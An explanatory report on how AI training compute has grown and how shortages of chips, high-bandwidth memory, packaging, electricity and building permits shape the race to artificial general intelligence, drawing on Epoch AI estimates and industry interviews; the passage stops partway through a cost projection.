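# How Compute and Hardware Limits Affect the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence

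## Training compute, AI chips and what it would mean to be first

The most capable AI models are large neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer trains such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and correcting the parameters slightly at each step. This takes so much simple arithmetic that only tens of thousands of specialized chips in data centers can finish it within months. The supply of those chips, and of the electricity, buildings and money they require, limits how large a model anyone can train. Many of the largest AI organizations now aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. How much hardware each organization can get affects when AGI is built and who builds it.

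### Operations, chips and the size of a training run

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. Researchers write these large totals as powers of ten, such as 1e26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

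An AI chip performs thousands of these operations side by side. The standard for comparison is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Its predecessor, the A100, reaches about 0.3e15, and a chip of the later Blackwell generation reaches about 2.5e15. Because developers run mixtures of chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, so that a chip 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI.

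Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × duration

The third factor is necessary because chips stand idle while data arrive from memory or across the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its methods, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. For a system of 100,000 H100s at 40%, running for three and a half months (about 9.07 million seconds), the sum is:

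100,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 9.07e6 s ≈ 3.6e26 FLOP

The essay *Slowdown After 2028* uses these assumptions for the leading models trained in 2024, such as xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, it gives about 24,000 A100s and 2e25 FLOP. At the same 40% utilization, that run would have lasted about 80 days. Training compute increased eighteenfold from GPT-4 to the 2024 models.

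| | GPT-4 (2022) | 100,000 H100s (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 24,000 | 100,000 | 4.2× |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 0.3e15 | 1e15 | 3.3× |
| Share of peak achieved | 40% | 40% | none |
| Duration | about 80 days | 105 days | 1.3× |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2e25 | 3.6e26 | 18× |

Better chips did much of the work, but the largest factor was simply buying more of them.

The same total can also be worked out from the model. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and four more when the training program works out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 60 trillion tokens, would therefore need 3.6e26 FLOP, the whole output of the hypothetical system above.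 (In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use only part of their computing power to train the models they release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI when safety is uncertain, divides a developer's computing among serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Serving customers is a form of *inference*, which means running a model after training. Developers also use inference to generate training data for the next model, so inference and training are not cleanly separate. *R&D compute* covers both training runs and research experiments.

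The final training run is a small part of that R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs for released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, it estimated shares of 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai), based on documents they filed before going public. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final run's share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

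In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used only about a twentieth of the total. A developer short of chips can therefore protect its largest training run for a while by cutting other uses, though it would lose customers or do less research.

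### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Among the top models, it has risen roughly 10,000-fold over that period. The trend predates language models, as an earlier Epoch AI analysis found that training compute grew fourfold to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

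Developers disclose little about the training compute of their latest models. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at above 1e26 FLOP. That same month, Anthropic made one of the last statements by a closed developer about the size of a particular training run. It told the academic Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for their most resource-intensive models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025), developers' average openness score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training compute was among the most opaque subjects.

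*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 62 models up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had none, including every one released in 2026. The sample does not cover every model, but the estimates it lacks are for models at the frontier.

Outsiders estimate training compute from hints about cost, chips and test scores. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP but labels the figure "speculative", meaning the true value may be up to 31 times higher or lower. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year from there, the largest model of December 2026 would have used about 5e27 FLOP. No developer has published a figure that would confirm or refute this.

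### Why more compute has gone with more capability

More compute allows a model to have more parameters and train on more data; doubling both takes four times the compute. The usual explanation for why this helps is that text describes a huge number of individually rare things, and a model has to see each one repeatedly before it handles it well, so a larger training run lets it learn more of them. Performance has improved along fairly smooth curves, known as scaling laws, with diminishing returns, as each further step takes a multiple of the compute of the last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes these laws as highly predictive over a limited range but notes cases where they break down. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributed 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to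 higher training compute, based on one test of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro. The same study found that among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient with their compute than others.

*Effective compute* accounts for better algorithms by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If algorithms have become three times as efficient in a year, a training run of 3.6e26 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.1e27 FLOP with the previous year's algorithms. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three, and they cite estimates as high as six.

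### Artificial general intelligence, and being first to it

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can do the work of human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts. Researchers have never settled on one meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out several in current use:

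- AI that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level;
- AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person;
- AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last definition is much harder to meet than the others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with adapted psychological tests in ten areas. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness.

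The choice of definition can move the date of AGI by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites expert surveys in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people is 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor is 2116. At the other extreme, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models may already have reached a kind of AGI. It also notes that many definitions come from the companies selling the models, which makes agreement less likely.

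It may be unclear which developer is first, since one may lead in software engineering and another in breadth. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes an "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, from AI that dominates top experts at virtually everything. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the group's estimate that going from the first to the second would take a year and a half at full speed, which is enough time for another developer to take the lead.

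A model also exists inside a company before anyone outside can use it. Developers spend the R&D compute for a model several months before its release, as Denain and Wu point out, and some models stay private. Stanford HAI found that the gap between the top models narrowed during 2025. When developers are only months apart, they may release their models in a different order than they built them.

As of December 2026, the leading Western developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the one with the most computing power at the end of 2025 had nearly three times as much as the one with the least. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai.

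### Slower growth is not a halt

Several forecasters expect the growth of training compute to slow within a few years, mainly because spending cannot keep multiplying. According to Epoch AI's data, computing power per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. If budgets stayed flat and that rate held, training compute would still grow, but a fivefold increase would take four years instead of one.

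Capability also depends on more than the size of the final training run. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on general data (pre-training), where new techniques for teaching models to reason could match the effect of roughly ten times more pre-training. This progress still required hardware. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in the same period, and much of that paid for experiments, so a long chip shortage could also slow the search for better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats a plateau, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration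 as all plausible before 2030.

It remains unclear whether any slowdown in the growth of frontier training would last once companies finish the data centers now under construction, and how hardware limits affect which developer first reaches a major leap in capability. On the second question, the most important date is when a developer has the capability in house, because an AI that speeds up research can start doing so before any customer has access to it.

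## Where the supply of AI computing runs short: chips, memory, power and buildings

An AI chip passes through factories in several countries before it can be used, and at most steps only a few companies can do the work. The companies that design the chips, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, mostly leave the manufacturing to foundries, outside factories that print the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Workers cut the wafers into chips, join each chip to its memory and mount the result in a server. The server then needs a rack, a building and electricity. A shortage at any step holds up the rest, and in 2026 several steps had shortages at once.

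### From lithography machine to finished chip

Printing the finest circuits requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Both the foundries and the memory makers need these machines, and ASML depends on the German company Carl Zeiss for their mirrors. In the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected ASML to make about 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. He said Zeiss had only recently accepted that it would need to make enough mirrors for that many. He thought anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them a machine for $400 million could resell it for more than $1 billion.

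Nearly all leading AI chips come from one foundry company, TSMC, which makes most of them in Taiwan. Foundries name each generation of their technology by a length in nanometers (nm), and the newest AI chips are moving to 3 nm. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3 nm output had reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026 but still fell short of demand. That month, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and advanced packaging, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the supply.

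The size of the problem is easier to see in gigawatts (GW), the unit in which the industry now measures data centers. Dwarkesh Patel quoted an estimate that Dylan Patel had given him a few months earlier. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. At TSMC's output of June 2026:

175,000 wafers × 12 months = 2.1 million wafers a year

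2.1 million ÷ 55,000 wafers per GW ≈ 38 GW a year

That would take every 3 nm wafer TSMC makes, including those for phones and laptops. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 GW of AI computing in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. If all 70 GW were Vera Rubin systems, they would need 3.85 million 3 nm wafers, nearly twice what TSMC would make in a year at its mid-2026 rate. This estimate is rough because some new data centers will use older chips and later designs will need different numbers of wafers.

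TSMC is expanding, but new plants take years. *TSMC earnings call* (Zhang Yaqi, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way. They include a second plant in Arizona, due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3 nm plant in Taiwan, due in the first half of 2028. TSMC told investors in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *TSMC sees no sign of slowing chip demand*, in Korean). It expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and said chipmaking equipment was also hard to get.

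*High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is fast, stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and holds the model while it runs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). One reason is that newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the earlier H200 has 141.

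By August 2026, memory makers had allocated much of their 2027 output, according to industry sources (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October, the company said the shortage could last through 2030 and that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

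SK Hynix's forecasts deserve some caution because a memory maker gains when its customers expect a long shortage. Its accounts are stronger evidence that supply is short. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, an 80% margin that would be hard to sustain if buyers could get enough memory elsewhere. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for the EUV machines they need.

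Packaging then joins the chip and its memory. TSMC's process, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot provide enough connections between them. TSMC also does most of this packaging, so even a customer that finds another source of memory usually still needs TSMC to finish the chip.

### Racks, buildings and electricity

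Manufacturers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards, which go into servers and then racks, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. Nvidia's standard large system puts 72 chips in one rack. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks with its GB200 chips and 21,000 with the newer GB300, or 3.4 million chips in all. Assembly is less concentrated than chipmaking, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta compete for the work. There is less public information about shortages at this step. Epoch AI's estimates of component supply, for example, leave out networking equipment and other parts of the rack.

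Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, often called hyperscalers, own most of the largest AI data centers, along with SpaceXAI. The hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is quick for construction on this scale, but owners still have to commit to a building well before its chips exist.

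A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. A 1 GW data center uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Data centers also use power for things other than computing, largely cooling, so analysts distinguish total facility power from the IT power that reaches the equipment.

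Developers can ship chips anywhere, but they need electricity at the site, either from the local grid or from generators they install. Dylan Patel says some people have bought gas turbines just to resell them to data center builders. In November 2026 Anthropic bought orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators, about a third of the 5 GW or more of computing that Patel expected the company to have by the end of the year.

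AI companies were also looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts (MW) while gigawatt projects lagged. It would take 33 to 50 of these to replace one 1 GW site. With equipment like that in Colossus 2, each would hold the equivalent of roughly 30,000 to 50,000 H100s. That is plenty for serving users, whose requests can be handled at any site, but less useful for a large training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly.

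Permission to build data centers has also become harder to get. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local data center measures and sided against the industry in nearly all, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and each applies only locally. But Dylan Patel estimates that about 70% of the world's new AI power capacity is in the United States, so American local politics can affect the global total.

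### Why the scarcest input keeps changing

A finished data center needs all of these inputs in fairly fixed proportions. A surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another, so the scarcest input sets the total:

new capacity = the smallest of (capacity the logic wafers allow, capacity the memory allows, capacity the packaging allows, capacity the powered buildings allow)

"Logic" here means the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, as opposed to the memory. Suppose that in some year there are enough logic wafers for 40 GW, enough memory for 35 GW, enough packaging for 45 GW and enough powered buildings for 50 GW. The industry can complete only 35 GW, because memory is the scarcest input, and another 10 GW of power plants would add nothing. If memory makers raised output by 30%, there would be enough memory for 45.5 GW, but the total would rise only to 40 GW, because logic would then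 be the scarcest input. Investment that removes one shortage often adds less capacity than expected because another input becomes the limit.

All three chip components have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, but the main limit has changed over time. Packaging was the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main limit during 2025.

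Two other changes had the same effect. The four designers moved to chips with more memory, and US export controls stopped nearly all HBM sales to China. This freed some supply, but American demand grew fast enough to absorb nearly all of it by the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027 and logic chips to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

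Logic was easier to obtain for a while because AI chip designers could outbid other buyers of wafers, such as makers of phone chips, without waiting for TSMC to add capacity. In 2025 the four designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They couldn't get much more HBM by outbidding other industries, since almost all of it already went into AI chips.

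AI's 12% share of wafers can grow about eightfold before AI has taken every wafer, and it will stop well short of that because Apple and others also pay well for 3 nm chips. After that, AI computing can grow only as fast as TSMC adds plants and designers get more out of each wafer. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown at single-digit rates. That slow growth matters more as AI goes from being a small customer to the largest one, which helps explain why TSMC plans to put most of its new capacity into its advanced generations.

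Shortages can also return. The packaging shortage eased in 2025 but was back by September 2026, as TSMC's customers ordered more and larger chips. Supply sometimes jumps, too. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Because the new chips were also more powerful, the computing capacity it shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

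### The largest single sites

The largest data centers are where all of these inputs have to come together in one place. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Some of the record holders, with its projections from that date:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
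|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million (projected) |
| October 2027 | Google Goodnight | 2.0 million (projected) |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million (projected) |
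| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million (projected) |

Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to about 1.5 million. It does not expect any site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. After that, it expects the record to return to the trend, but only just. If the past growth rate continued, the record in January 2028 would be about 5.3 million, and Meta Hyperion would be 30% below that.

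The growth rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten past records. When Epoch AI randomly varied its estimates of the sites' sizes and opening dates, the estimated rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The analysis covered only about a quarter of the world's AI computing, but Epoch AI focused on finding the largest sites, so it probably missed few that would have held the record.

Power at the largest site has grown more slowly, with the record doubling every ten months since mid-2024. The two rates differ because newer chips do more work for each watt:

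computing: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3-fold a year

power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3-fold a year

3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43

If power explains a 2.3-fold increase, efficiency has to supply a further 43%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The match may be partly coincidence, since the same overview also says efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, or only 29% a year. At either rate, most of the growth would still come from more power.

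Efficiency also affects which site has the most computing capacity. In November 2026, New Carlisle, in Indiana, drew about 1,037 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity, because its chips do more per watt than the Amazon chips at New Carlisle.

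These records show how much computing one site can hold. The largest training run may be smaller or larger than that, because a company may divide a site among many jobs or connect several sites for one. Dylan Patel says Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model over about two months using less than 200 MW at any one time, when it had far more power in total. If he is right, the largest sites of 2026 have room for considerably bigger runs, and training compute could keep growing even in a year without a new record.

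### Chips or power: what will bind next

Dylan Patel expects logic chips and memory to be the limit on AI computing by 2030, and he does not expect electricity to be the limit in the United States. One reason is that a developer could pay twice the usual price for electricity, or buy expensive generators, and the extra cost would still be small compared with the revenue. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run one megawatt of computing for a year costs about $0.9 million. By Patel's figures, customers typically pay $10 million to $15 million a year to rent that much AI computing, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from it.

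Dwarkesh Patel objected that money ought to solve the chip shortage too. He estimated that investing about $6 billion in chip factories is enough to produce 1 GW of new computing capacity every year. Over five years, the first year's gigawatt would run for five years, the next for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At his assumed revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt-year, that would bring in $1.5 trillion. Even at the $50 billion that Anthropic has reached, it would bring in $750 billion, more than a hundred times the factory investment. He found it hard to believe that an industry with so much to gain would let a shortage of mirrors limit production.

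Dylan Patel agreed that supply would expand, but expected it to happen slowly. High prices for AI services reach companies at the far end of the supply chain only after a delay, and those companies hesitate to build for demand they have not yet seen. AI developers also cannot pay for everything themselves. He expected them to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, while the industry as a whole would need about $2 trillion of investment. He conceded that an extra $10 billion for Zeiss would make a difference, but did not expect anyone to provide it in the next few years. His figure of 100 EUV machines a year therefore depends on how companies behave as much as on what is physically possible.

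TSMC's assessment supports his view, at least for the near future. The company said in October that it had examined its customers' finances, data center construction and electricity supply, and had sent a team to the United States to check power and building sites. It concluded that demand exceeded what it could make, as Park reported. TSMC had a reason to sound confident, since technology shares were falling that day on fears that AI spending would slow. But it would bear much of the loss if its new factories stood idle, and it kept to its plan to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026.

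Others give more weight to power and buildings. Epoch AI calls power a key constraint on AI data centers. SK Hynix's shares lost half their value between mid-2026 and late October, which Ganglani attributes partly to continuing delays in data center construction and partly to doubts about returns. Anthropic's purchase of generator orders and the search for small sites suggest that electricity was the more urgent problem for some developers in late 2026.

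The cost argument is also weaker for permits than for electricity, because a company can pay more for a turbine but cannot always overcome a town's opposition by spending more. Dylan Patel expects restrictions to reduce supply and raise costs. He mentioned a ban in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make data centers pay their neighbors' property taxes. His confidence about American power is easier to defend when applied to how much electricity the country can generate than to where companies will be allowed to use it.

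Both views can be right, because a lack of sites can hold back individual developers while chip supply limits the industry as a whole. As long as chips are scarcer than sites worldwide, rejecting a project mostly moves its chips to another county or country. The developer loses months, and a competitor with a finished building may get the chips instead, but the world's total computing power hardly changes. If enough places refuse projects, or enough grid connections come late, finished chips will sit unused, and power and permits will limit everyone. TSMC's October assessment suggests that the industry as a whole had not reached that point.

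### Demand for tokens against supply

A shortage matters more the faster demand for AI grows. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for them grows about tenfold.

The supply estimate begins by assuming that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. A model first reads the whole prompt at once, which is mainly arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, and the memory in a 72-chip rack can deliver 576,000 gigabytes a second, so each fetch takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Many users can share a fetch, so serving hundreds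 of people at once takes far less chip time per person than serving one.

Long prompts use up this capacity quickly. They need more arithmetic, and the chips also have to reread a stored record of the prompt for every new token. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 real tests and arrived at a separate capacity for each length of prompt. On the demand side, it considered what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple. That gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year, so the upper figure would overtake capacity as follows:

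| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Capacity (tokens written per second) | Time until 4 billion a second, growing tenfold a year, exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 18 months |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | already exceeded |

With the lower figure of 200 million, the shortage would still be about ten months away for the longest prompts and more than four years away for the shortest. It therefore first affects AI agents that work through large amounts of code, and affects people asking short questions much later, if at all.

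The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the comparison. It comes mainly from the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed. They could process only as many as their capacity allowed, so they must have managed much of that growth by using smaller models, more efficient software or idle chips. Epoch AI wanted to know how fast demand would grow for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, which no one has measured directly. It acknowledges that its proxies are imperfect, and that better efficiency both attracts new uses and moves existing ones to smaller models.

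For some kinds of work, supply has also grown faster than the 3.4-fold estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for serving AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Newer hardware has improved more in memory and in the connections between chips than in arithmetic, and agents depend heavily on both. At that rate, demand growing tenfold a year would outgrow supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9.

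Prices and rationing are better evidence that computing was scarce in 2026. Anthropic cut its customers' usage limits at busy times of day. Dylan Patel reports that rents had begun to rise above the usual $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. He also reports that SpaceX, which had built capacity before it had a customer, charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million. He still expected most computing to cost less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. Most builders cannot borrow until a customer has signed, so they must set a price before they know how scarce computing will be when the building opens.

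## Why the growth of training compute is expected to slow

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A frontier developer can outpace chip production for a while by spending more, taking over chips that others would have used, and training each model for longer. Forecasters give four reasons to expect a slowdown: larger projects take longer to build, one training system may cost more than anyone will pay, frontier developers already use a large share of the world's chips, and very long training runs stop being worthwhile.

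### Larger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made the argument about lead times in 2025. Because nobody knows how much the next tenfold increase in computing will earn, they expect investors to pay for one increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, so a thousandfold jump from there would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

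Going step by step is safer, but each step lasts as long as it takes to get the hardware, train a model and release it. Edelman and Ho estimated how that time grows with the size of the investment:

| What the developer mainly has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
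| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by about 4.5 years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold increases. That is about 1.1 years per tenfold increase, which Edelman and Ho round to one.

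Their example is OpenAI, which in mid-2025 probably had computing worth more than $15 billion, growing about 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars is about 67 times as much, so at that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in 5.3 years, around 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it around 2035. The delay is longer than one year per tenfold increase because each step starts late and then takes longer than the one before. To grow 67-fold in ten years, OpenAI's computing would need to grow only about 1.5-fold a year on average.

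Edelman and Ho had several doubts about their estimate. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government-backed crash program could speed up construction further. Investors might also learn to predict a model's earnings from test results instead of waiting for its release. Edelman and Ho thought the true effect might be half as large as they had estimated, but they were confident of its direction.

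Construction since then has matched the faster end of their table. Epoch AI currently estimates that large American sites take 2.1 years from the first land clearing until the whole facility can draw 1 GW, not counting earlier planning. Colossus 2 was quicker. The Decoder reported that work began on March 7, 2025, and 17 months later the site had 946 MW of IT power. It already had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, seven months after the start. A developer can use the first building while contractors finish the others, so investors see results sooner than the full construction time suggests. The projected date for Meta's Hyperion has also moved earlier. Edelman and Ho gave late 2029 or 2030 for a site of more than 1.5 GW, and Epoch AI (2026) now projects about 1.6 GW in 2028.

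Spending has not slowed either. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Both companies' growth rates exceed the 2.2-fold rate that longer lead times were supposed to reduce.

The argument is stronger for chip factories. The table gives the investment of a single developer, but all developers share the same factories. Although no developer had invested $300 billion in computing by 2026, the industry was spending more than twice that in a year. TSMC's next large plants will not start volume production until 2027 and 2028. The longest lead time in the table therefore began to affect the world's supply of chips earlier than the table implies.

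Lead times also affect a developer's total computing power before they affect its largest training run. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep training compute growing fivefold for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. They therefore expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

### The price of one training system

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, projected the cost of the chips, networking and buildings behind a single frontier run. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $4 million with everything included, and OpenAI's Abilene site was to have 400,000 to 500,000 of these chips in 2026:

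400,000 ÷ 72 × $4 million ≈ $22 billion

500,000 ÷ 72 × $4 million ≈ $28 billion

The 100,000-chip systems of 2024 had cost $4 billion to $5 billion, so the cost was rising about 2.35-fold a year. Extending that by two years at a time gives:

2028: $25 billion × 2.35² ≈ $140 billion

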